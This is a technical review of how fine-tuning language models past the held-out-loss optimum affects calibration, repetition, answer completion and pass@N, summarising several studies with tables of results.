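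| Overtrained | 0.1 | 76% | 0.622 |
| Overtrained further | 0.01 | 88% | 0.725 |
| Overtrained further still | 0.001 | 94% | 0.906 |

The symptom weight grows quickly at first because all ten patients contribute to it. At the likelihood optimum, it gives new patients the correct 70% probability of illness A. After that, the model lowers its training loss by memorising names. The symptom weight also keeps rising, because a higher value lowers the loss on the seven A patients and the name weights can cancel its effect on the three B patients. New patients have no name weight to cancel it, so their predicted probability of illness A approaches 100% with enough training.

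The first six points of overconfidence add only 0.011 to the held-out loss. A developer could easily miss them.

A large language model could in principle memorise the ten names and still give everyone else 70%. The minimal model can also represent that solution, by keeping the symptom weight where it was at the optimum and changing only the name weights, but gradient descent doesn't find it here.

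### Why the logits keep growing

Even when the model is nearly certain of a training answer, each training step still raises that answer's logit slightly. With a learning rate of 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 50% reaches about 90% after 10 steps, 99% after 100 and 99.9% after 1,000. The logit grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it has no upper limit.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for linear classifiers. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, no finite weights minimise the log loss, because doubling them always lowers it. Under gradient descent, the weights after t steps are

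$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

The vector ŵ is the fixed direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The remainder ρ is small by comparison. Which class the model picks depends only on the direction of the weights, which settles during training, while its confidence also depends on their length, which keeps growing. If the final direction misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t. In the ten-patient example, the symptom weight eventually grows at 4/11 the rate of the training logits, but still without limit.

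Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise developers to use the error rate to decide when to stop, because the rising loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse". That is right if only the chosen label matters, but the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct label fell from 59% to 31%.

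*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares early stopping with training to convergence in logistic regression with noisy labels. The model has at least as many effective parameters as training examples, so it can fit the noise. If training stops at the best time, the calibration error shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If training continues forever, the held-out log loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which a developer doesn't know, so in practice they would have to choose when to stop using a held-out set.

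Memorising also raises the error rate in many of the problems that Wu and colleagues analyse, but the error rate fell in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Accuracy can apparently rise or fall when a model fits its training data completely.

These proofs cover plain gradient descent on simple models over unlimited time. Fine-tuning runs usually have a shrinking learning rate and sometimes weight decay, which pulls weights back towards zero, and both limit how much the weights grow. Hyperfitting, in which training continues on a very small dataset until the loss is near zero, comes closest to the conditions in the proofs. The proofs explain why confidence drifts upwards in ordinary fine-tuning, but not how far it rises in 5 or 15 epochs.

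### The image classifiers of 2017

Researchers had already seen this problem in image recognition. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

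Guo and colleagues then followed the log loss and error rate of a 110-layer network on test data during training. Both dropped at epoch 250, when the learning rate was cut. After that the log loss rose, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Their explanation, as above, is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

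The result has not held for all later networks. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. They found that model size and the amount of pretraining didn't fully explain the improvement, and they suggest that architecture is a major factor. A large, accurate network can therefore be well calibrated.

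Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast between image classifiers and language models to training practice. Developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training. This is a fair description of pretraining, but OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 epochs, continuing past the lowest held-out loss as classifier developers often do, and judged them by human ratings and reward-model scores instead of the error rate.

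### Where the argument may fail

The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss need not be calibrated. Early stopping compares a model with its earlier and later checkpoints, whereas local loss optimality compares it with versions whose confidence has been adjusted. When Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, calibration loss and refinement loss were lowest at different epochs. The two add up to the total loss, so when the total is at its minimum, one can be falling only if the other is rising. If a model is still getting better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones at the likelihood optimum, its calibration is therefore already getting worse.

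There are signs of this in language models too. In *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024), researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on chat data. The first two epochs switched order in perplexity after the researchers averaged the weights of several checkpoints and rescaled the model's confidence. Because they did both, the reversal can't be attributed to calibration alone.

A bigger problem is that the optimum depends on the data. Developers normally measure held-out loss in SFT on prompts and answers from the same collection as the training set, so a model could be well calibrated on those and overconfident about medicine or law. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory strictly implies calibration only on the training distribution. They argue that pretraining data is broad enough to cover many kinds of question, but expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions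 built around common misconceptions. Most SFT datasets are much narrower than pretraining data.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, see this mismatch as the reason instruction tuning harms calibration. They cite a theorem that bounds a model's calibration error on unfamiliar data. The bound gets looser as the model's internal features become less varied, and earlier work found that fine-tuning reduces this variety. But a looser bound allows a larger error without implying one, and the theorem also assumes that each pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. If the explanation is right, calibration on other questions could suffer in the first epoch, while held-out loss is still falling, and stopping at the optimum wouldn't prevent it.

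Held-out loss also averages over all tokens, though some matter much more than others. In a 100-token answer, 3 tokens might state facts while the other 97 are phrasing and layout. If the loss on each of those 97 tokens rises by 0.5, the average rises by 0.485 even though the model's confidence in its facts hasn't changed. If instead the model's confidence in the three factual tokens climbs from 70% to 94% while its accuracy stays at 70%, the average rises by less than 0.01, which a slight improvement in phrasing would hide. This is consistent with the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues, because a model can be calibrated when replies are grouped by meaning and miscalibrated when they are grouped by wording.

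Finally, Nakkiran and colleagues predict that models will be calibrated after SFT as well as after pretraining, since both use log loss, and their measurements of base and instruct models broadly fit. But the prediction assumes that no easy adjustment to the model would lower its loss on new text. Once a model is well past the optimum, there are no longer grounds for that assumption, so the theory predicts little about its calibration. This doesn't prove that calibration on any particular set of questions has got worse.

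## Do samples keep improving after held-out loss starts to rise?

Samples often keep improving up to a point, but experiments have measured improvement in different ways. In one study, raters preferred the prose of heavily overtrained models, mainly because those models had stopped repeating themselves. In another, models trained many times on the same small dataset solved more mathematics and science problems, largely because they had learned to finish their answers. On a set of commercial tasks, training past the likelihood optimum barely improved the answers and made the models worse at following instructions.

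### Hyperfitting

Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, base models tend to get stuck repeating the same sentence. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this repetition mostly disappeared after models were fine-tuned on a very small dataset until the training loss was almost zero.

The models had between 1.1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each trained for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. The learning rate was low, to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining, and there was no weight decay. Held-out loss never fell. By that measure, the base model was the likelihood optimum and the whole run was overtraining.

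Carlsson and colleagues tested each model on 300 passages from Wikipedia, BBC News and a fiction collection. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and let it write the rest, up to a total of 128 or 256 tokens. Three freelance raters then compared each continuation with the original. The score is the share of comparisons in which the rater preferred the model's text or called the two equally good. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model can score 50% even if raters preferred the original more often than the model's text.

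| Model | Decoding | Score at 128 tokens | Score at 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, base | greedy | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, hyperfitted | greedy | 44.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | greedy | 35.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | top-p | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hyperfitted | greedy | 50.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | greedy | 48.7% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hyperfitted | greedy | 55.9% | 52.4% |

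Hyperfitting brought TinyLlama level with a base model more than 60 times its size on the longer passages. But base models do worst with greedy decoding, so top-p sampling is a fairer comparison. It draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p (here 0.9), and researchers invented it partly to prevent loops. Against top-p sampling from the same base model, the hyperfitted Llama 3.1 8B was level at 128 tokens and 4 points ahead at 256. With 300 passages, a 4-point lead could be due to chance. DeepSeek 7B also had no lead at 128 tokens but was almost 10 points ahead at 256.

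The training text made a large difference. In a separate comparison at 256 tokens, the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 24% on average. Hyperfitting it on fiction raised this to 41%, on Wikipedia to 51% and on BBC News to 66%. The model trained on news did best even at continuing fiction. Carlsson and colleagues found no clear link between the type of training text and the type of passage a model continued well, and did not explain the differences in score.

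The models rarely copied their training data. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than 10 tokens with it, and when the researchers blocked copying, the 8B model's score at 256 tokens fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

Raters seem to have mostly rewarded the absence of repetitive loops. The type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total, is a simple measure of repetition. Over the last 96 tokens of the longer passages, the ratio was 0.35 for the base Llama 3.1 8B, 0.63 for the hyperfitted version and 0.74 for the original texts. Raters never agreed that a text was good if its ratio was below about 0.4.

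Hyperfitting improved the models' prose but lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.6% to 60.2%, and DeepSeek 7B lost about one point.

### What happened to the probabilities

Carlsson and colleagues also measured the models' predictions on the 300 original passages. Their table gives entropy without a unit, which is needed to compare it with log loss. Base-2 logarithms give bits and natural logarithms give nats, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. The base Llama 3.1 8B had an entropy of 3.47 and a perplexity of 13.1, which is a log loss of 2.57 nats or 3.71 bits.

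The earlier figures are almost certainly in bits. Entropy and log loss match in a calibrated model, so 3.47 makes sense in bits, but in nats it would mean that the base model was severely underconfident. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding et al., 2026) reports entropies of 2.1 to 2.6 nats, or 3.0 to 3.7 bits, for four other small base models.

| Llama 3.1 8B on original passages | Base | Hyperfitted |
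|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.1 | 103 |
| Log loss, in bits | 3.71 | 6.69 |
| Entropy, in bits | 3.47 | 1.46 |
| Probability of the top token | 48.4% | 74.4% |
| Probability of the top five tokens together | 73.9% | 92.3% |

The base model's entropy was 0.24 bits below its log loss, so its probabilities were only slightly too confident. Hyperfitting widened the gap to 5.23 bits. The model's predictions became much more concentrated, while the geometric mean of the probability it gave the right token fell from about 8% to about 1%. This is severe overconfidence at the token level, and it would still be severe if the entropies were actually in nats, not bits (an entropy of 1.46 against a log loss of 4.63).

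One passage began "Negative press coverage of Manchester", and the next word was "City". Nothing in those words shows which football club is meant. The base model was reasonably unsure, giving "United" 42% and "City" 21%. The hyperfitted model gave "United" 93% and "City" 2%, so its loss on that word was 5.6 bits instead of 2.3. Neither "Manchester" nor "United" appears in the fiction it had trained on, so it had not learned this preference by memorising a sentence about the club.

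Which token ends up with nearly all the probability depends partly on chance. When Carlsson and colleagues repeated the training with the same data in a different order, the resulting models disagreed about the most likely token at roughly 30% of positions. Swapping two of the 2,000 passages was enough to cause this disagreement.

The hyperfitted model probably didn't become more accurate as it became more confident, either. When Li and colleagues hyperfitted TinyLlama, its top prediction remained wrong for roughly the same share of held-out tokens. If Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way, its confidence in its top prediction rose by 26 percentage points with little or no gain in accuracy.

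These measurements concern stories, encyclopaedia articles and news, where many continuations are acceptable. They don't show that a hyperfitted model would be equally overconfident when answering factual questions. Llama's perplexity rose only from 8.7 to 12.1 on the text of the MMLU questions, where fewer continuations are acceptable.

### More than extra confidence

Hyperfitting makes predictions sharper, so it might just have the same effect as lowering the temperature. Temperature is a number that divides all of a model's logits before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens more likely and the rest less likely, without changing their order.

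Li and colleagues tested this idea on TinyLlama, hyperfitting it by training for 260 epochs on 2,000 examples. They lowered the base model's temperature to about 0.59, where its average entropy nearly matched that of the hyperfitted model (0.88 and 0.86 nats). At that temperature, the base model's type-token ratio was unchanged at 0.40, and 60% of its word pairs were repeats. The hyperfitted model had a ratio of 0.68 and 14% repeats.

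This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because its result was nearly guaranteed. The models generated text by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and temperature doesn't change which token that is. Lowering the base model's temperature therefore leaves its loops essentially unchanged.

Hyperfitting changed the top token in 43% of steps. In a closer look at 256 steps, about 26% of the hyperfitted model's choices had ranked between 2nd and 10th in the base model, and 13% had ranked lower. When Li and colleagues added a fixed boost in the base model for the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most, the model became more repetitive. Hyperfitting must therefore promote tokens according to context, rather than favouring certain words everywhere.

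Hyperfitting sharpens the model's distribution and also changes how tokens rank by probability. Raising the temperature could undo the sharpening but not the change in ranking, so no single temperature will recover the base model's probabilities.

The effect isn't universal. When Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the type-token ratio of its output (distinct words divided by total words) rose from 0.32 to 0.43, but the share of repeated word pairs barely moved, from 66% to 65%. Using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, cut that share to 25%. The study used no human raters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that counting distinct words doesn't measure whether a text is coherent or true.

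### Many epochs on little data

Hyperfitting makes a base model better at continuing text, but most developers fine-tune for other reasons. Kopiczko and colleagues studied a more practical case, teaching base models to reason at length before answering. They trained the models on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, taken from the collection the Olmo 3 team used.

The researchers held the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples. One run made a single pass through 51,200 examples, another made two passes through 25,600, and so on down to 400 examples with 128 passes. Each run started from the base model and had its own complete learning-rate schedule. They had chosen the learning rate to suit the single-pass run, so it didn't favour repetition.

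The table shows average accuracy on two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
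| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo 3's accuracy more than doubled by 16 epochs and then stayed level, even though its held-out loss rose and its entropy fell with more epochs. But Qwen3-8B lost 7 points of accuracy between 16 and 128 epochs, and Qwen3-4B peaked at 8 epochs and had lost more than half of its accuracy by 128. Qwen3-4B also memorised fastest, predicting 96% of its training tokens correctly after 8 epochs and 99.9% after 16.

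Since more epochs also meant fewer examples, Qwen3-4B's decline could come from too many passes, too little variety in 400 examples, or both. For the same reason, the table doesn't show what happens when a single run continues past its likelihood optimum.

### Learning to finish

Much of this gain came from the model finishing more of its attempts. An attempt counted as wrong if the model hadn't given an answer within 30,000 tokens. Olmo 3 finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs.

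Kopiczko and colleagues published a separate breakdown of Olmo 3's 792 attempts at GPQA questions, again with the number of updates fixed.

| Epochs | Finished attempts | Right answers | Accuracy among finished attempts | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 (31%) | 105 | 43% | 139 |
| 4 | 488 (62%) | 223 | 46% | 265 |
| 16 | 781 (99%) | 317 | 41% | 464 |

The number of right answers tripled, but a finished answer was no more likely to be right than before. The model's reasoning may still have improved, because the questions the one-epoch model finished were probably easier, and keeping almost the same accuracy across nearly all the questions may have taken more skill. Between 1 and 16 epochs, the model gained 537 finished answers and 212 right ones, a rate of 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

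The number of finished but wrong answers also more than tripled. A wrong answer gets the same benchmark score as an unfinished attempt, but it can mislead a user when it comes at the end of a long argument, while an unfinished attempt is obviously useless.

The one-epoch model was also a weak baseline, because the Olmo 3 team's own recipe used about 80 times as many examples, counting repeats. The experiment shows that repetition is an efficient way to use a small training budget, but not that it would improve a model that already finishes its answers reliably.

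### Two epochs or eight?

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) give nearly the opposite advice in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for business customers, and they used four customers' datasets on security, leasing, customer support and document editing. They trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs, so more epochs meant more updates on the same data. This is closer to a developer's usual choice of whether to keep training on the data at hand.

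Held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case and then rose steadily through the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Answer quality, as scored by a language model, didn't follow the loss. Qwen3-1.7B overfitted faster than the two larger models, much as Qwen3-4B peaked earlier than Qwen3-8B in the reasoning experiments.

The paper describes the judged scores inconsistently. In the detailed results, quality "holds or rises through eight epochs", and the judge rates the eight-epoch models as good as or better than the two-epoch ones. According to the introduction and conclusion, however, quality does not improve past about two epochs. The safest reading is that quality held roughly level and may have risen on some tasks.

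Even that may overstate the benefit of the extra epochs, because the evaluator wasn't independent of the training data. To make each training example, a model drafted an answer, the evaluator for that task criticised it, and the model revised it until it passed. The same evaluator then scored the fine-tuned models. Extra passes through answers revised to satisfy a particular evaluator could easily raise a model's scores from that evaluator without making the model more useful. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and added an outside check, IFEval, which uses a program to verify whether a model followed explicit instructions.

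On that test, scores fell with extra epochs in about half of the cases, most steeply on the instruction-heavy tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the customer-support data, and 0.34 after eight. Fine-tuning also lowered its scores on the other customers' tasks.

Some of this damage may come from the learning rate rather than the repetition. One extra eight-epoch run used a constant learning rate instead of lowering it towards the end. Its held-out loss was almost the same as with the lowered rate (0.13 against 0.14), but its IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. Two models trained for the same number of epochs to nearly the same loss can therefore differ greatly in how much they have forgotten.

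O'Neill and colleagues also found that replacing extra passes through 5,000 examples with new examples, while keeping the total number of examples seen the same, lowered held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered it further in all 18 comparisons.

This seems to contradict Kopiczko and colleagues, but the two teams used different measures. Baseten found that fresh data gave lower held-out loss than repeated data. In Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning experiments, repetition gave higher accuracy than fresh data, even as held-out loss got worse. Baseten also tested answer quality for these larger datasets, but used only 50 examples per model. The scores sometimes peaked at four epochs, but they were too noisy to show whether fresh data or repetition gives better answers.

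The starting models also differed. A model that scores 0.78 on IFEval before fine-tuning can already follow instructions and end its replies, so more training on format has little to teach it and could make it worse. The reasoning experiments started with base models that still had to learn both skills. Those experiments also included a test for forgetting, in which Olmo 3 lost less accuracy on MMLU from repeating 200 examples than from the same number of updates on new examples. But MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can keep its knowledge while getting worse at following instructions exactly.

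### Why loss and quality part ways

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts one particular answer written by someone else, while raters and benchmarks score the answer the model writes itself. A model that has settled on its own way of solving a problem may assign low probability to the wording of another solution and still reach the right result. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their experiments.

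Held-out loss can still be a useful guide to quality. When O'Neill and colleagues trained for one epoch and varied only the learning rate and batch size, models with lower held-out loss generally got higher scores from the judge. Loss was a worse guide when a model trained on the same data repeatedly or when models from different families were compared. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the datasets, but the judges gave the Llama models' answers lower scores.

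*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* gives one reason why accuracy can keep rising on multiple-choice tests.

That paper (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. Its accuracy kept improving after its held-out loss started to rise. Multiple-choice accuracy depends on how the loss on the right option compares with the losses on the wrong ones, and the gap between them kept widening.

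Suppose the loss on the right option rises from 2 to 2.5 nats while the loss on its only rival rises from 3 to 4.5. The right option becomes less probable, but its lead doubles from 1 nat to 2, so its share of the two options' combined probability rises from 73% to 88%. Wider gaps can turn wrong choices into right ones, but they also raise the model's confidence, and accuracy may not rise by the same amount.

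The improvement in longer answers has three main possible explanations: the model repeats itself less, it learns to finish, or the training draws out skills it already had. The evidence for less repetition is strongest in the hyperfitting experiments, where the original models looped and the raters disliked loops. Learning to finish accounts for most of Olmo 3's gain on GPQA. The first two explanations may overlap, since a model stuck in a loop never finishes its answer, but the published termination rates don't show how many unfinished attempts were loops.

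Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning draws out skill a model already has. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 for 16 epochs only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. It scored 29% on GPQA and 40% on AIME 2024, against 23% and 37% after training only on correct solutions. The model can hardly have learned the right answers from wrong ones, though it may have learned useful methods from them, and the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems. In hyperfitting, training on as few as 16 passages kept TinyLlama's type-token ratio above 0.5, and 16 passages are too little text to teach a model much about the world.

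The content of the examples still matters. With 16 epochs on 1,600 mathematics solutions, Olmo 3 averaged 36% when an 8-billion-parameter model had written the solutions and 21% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model had. If better solutions produce a better model, drawing out existing skill can't fully explain the benefit of repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues describe that benefit as an open problem.

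None of these explanations requires a model to misjudge its uncertainty. A model can avoid loops and end an answer properly while still assigning appropriate probabilities to two football clubs. In these experiments, though, the improvements came with sharper predictions, and the researchers didn't try to separate the two.

Samples don't always improve past the likelihood optimum. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned models on programming problems and measured how many problems they solved at least once in many attempts. Varied attempts help on this measure, because repeating a failed solution adds nothing. On the MBPP+ benchmark, the models solved 88.4% of problems after one or two epochs and 87.2% after three. The difference is small, but on every benchmark held-out loss reached its minimum before the third epoch, and the epoch with the lowest loss was among the best for solving problems.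 A developer who plans to draw many samples and keep one that works may have no reason to train past the optimum.

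## What happens to calibration as the number of epochs grows?

On multiple-choice questions, models usually become more overconfident as fine-tuning continues, and the change can begin within the first epoch. There is less evidence on longer answers, and it is more mixed.

The broadest study, *Confident in a Confidence Score*, covers six models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and three tasks: English–Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The researchers computed twelve confidence scores for each answer and used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well each score ranked the answers by quality.

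After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and rose in the other 104. 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant. Comparing the first epoch with the last is fairer, because a model without fine-tuning often doesn't attempt the task. Between those epochs, PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of those falls were statistically significant.

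The even split is partly an artefact. Some scores, such as average token probability, rise with confidence, while others, such as average token entropy, rise with doubt. The researchers didn't reverse the second kind before computing PRR. A model that gets better at ranking its answers can therefore be counted as improving on probability and getting worse on entropy. For BART on SQuAD, PRR changed by +0.626 for probability and −0.638 for entropy.

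The results are clearer for average token probability alone. Its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 model-task pairs, and four of the five falls were in mathematics. Between the first and last epochs, it rose in 15 of the 18, though most of the changes were smaller than 0.1. If further training had any effect on how well this score ranks answers, it was a slight improvement.

The researchers also fine-tuned models for ten epochs and measured PRR after each one. The largest drop between consecutive epochs was 0.290. That would be an improvement for a score that rises with doubt, but either way, one epoch can considerably change how useful a score is. The best score to use also changed during training.

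### Overconfident probabilities, underconfident samples?

To see where the rankings went wrong, the researchers tracked individual answers. They called an answer "relatively overconfident" if its confidence score rose while its quality fell, and "relatively underconfident" if the reverse happened. When confidence was measured by average token probability, most models tended towards overconfidence. Between the first epoch and the end of training, 51% of Llama 3.1's answers on SQuAD became relatively overconfident and 12% became relatively underconfident. Flan-T5 was an exception, with 80% of its answers in translation becoming relatively underconfident.

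The likely cause is that SFT raises the probability of text resembling the training answers, whether or not that text is right. From one epoch to the next, average token probability rose for 51% to 68% of answers, depending on the model and task. This mild drift adds up over ten epochs. When the confidence ranking of two answers changed from correct to incorrect, the quality of the answers had often not changed. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence was also slightly higher for items that resembled the training set.

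The consistency-based score in this analysis compares the wording of outputs from three runs of the model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The score seemed to become underconfident, since it often fell as quality rose. The paper found no clear trend in this score across epochs and does not explain what caused the underconfidence.

There may be nothing to explain. The formula measures disagreement between the three outputs, so a higher score means more doubt. If the researchers did not reverse it here either, the falling score means that the outputs agreed more. Answers that improved while agreeing more are not underconfident, and both kinds of score would then show that the model had become more confident.

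The study provides limited evidence about overtraining. PRR measures only ranking, and the models in the before-and-after comparison were trained with early stopping rather than deliberately overtrained.

One of its smaller experiments fixed training at 2,500 updates and varied the number of examples from 100 to 2,000, so the model made more passes over the smaller sets. PRR differed significantly between dataset sizes in only 13 of the 216 combinations. Repetition may have had little effect on ranking, but with three runs per setting the test would have missed modest effects.

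They also tested the scores on TruthfulQA, again with early stopping. After fine-tuning, token probability identified correct answers better in four of the six models and worse in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The highest AUROC was only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

### ECE during fine-tuning

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, measured calibration more directly. They fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, using LoRA, and read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. These are their results on SciQ, a set of science questions:

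| Model | Accuracy, early | Accuracy, late | ECE, early | ECE, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.0% | 93.4% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.3% | 96.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Late in training, the Llama model was therefore about 99.7% confident on average, so very few of its answers could have had low confidence. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, it finished with an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 17.2%, which implies an average confidence of about 98.5%.

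Calibration worsened even without repeated examples. Xie and colleagues used a checkpoint after 5 to 15 updates, or the pretrained model itself, as their well-calibrated early model. SciQ has 11,679 training questions, so on that dataset the checkpoint falls well within the first epoch. They didn't report held-out log loss, so the lowest ECE may have come before the likelihood optimum, as theory allows.

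Miscalibration was worse on questions from a different dataset. After training on ARC-Easy, Llama 3 had an ECE of 6.5% on the ARC-Easy test questions and 25.4% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions.

The extra confidence also seems to have come with little extra accuracy. When Xie and colleagues penalised the model for departing from the early model's predictions and internal features, its ECE on ARC-Challenge fell from 17.2% to 3.6%, while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%.

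In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained for much longer, fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for 20 epochs on each of six multiple-choice datasets without lowering the learning rate. The table gives the final results for ensembles, which average the predictions of five fine-tuned models. Single models were usually less accurate and less well calibrated.

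| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU, STEM | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 4.04 |

Giving each of four options a probability of 25% yields a log loss of 1.39. On the STEM questions, the ensemble's loss was nearly three times that, even though it was right far more often than chance. The geometric mean of the probability it gave the right option was below 2%.

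Calibration was worst on the smallest datasets, but these also had the hardest questions, so the table can't show how much of the damage came from memorising a few hundred examples. The number of updates doesn't explain the pattern, because the STEM models had only about 1,000 and the CommonsenseQA models had about 5,500. Stopping after one to three epochs usually improved calibration, and on the STEM questions it sometimes improved accuracy too.

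All these models were learning to pick an option. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the earliest study to follow calibration through general instruction tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for three epochs on either Alpaca, a set of model-written answers, or the same amount of OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. After each epoch, they measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text (a test of factual memory), and answering MMLU questions.

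ECE rose with further training in almost every case, while accuracy was generally stable. After one epoch, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its calibration then rapidly got worse. We would expect this pattern from overtraining, although three epochs of one model are weak evidence. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's answers are too alike, but they describe this explanation as largely intuition.

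With LoRA, the extra epochs raised ECE by only about 0.001. However, Xie et al. and Wang et al. both found severe overconfidence with LoRA, so it does not always prevent the problem. In *HypeLoRA* (2026), which used the older RoBERTa model, LoRA had lower ECE than full fine-tuning on two language tasks and higher ECE on two others.

A model with sharper predictions can also be better calibrated. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The fully fine-tuned RoBERTa had an average confidence of 96% and an ECE of 0.018, compared with 80% and 0.149 for a LoRA version.

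### Many attempts at one problem

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, approached overconfidence through its effect on search. If a program can check answers, a model can try a problem many times and needs to succeed only once. The share of problems solved in at least one of N attempts is called pass@N. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, it solves the problem in N attempts with probability

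$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, training it to give answers without showing its working. They then tested it on 500 other problems.

| Epochs | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
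| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With more epochs, the model got better at answering on the first attempt and worse at finding the answer in many.

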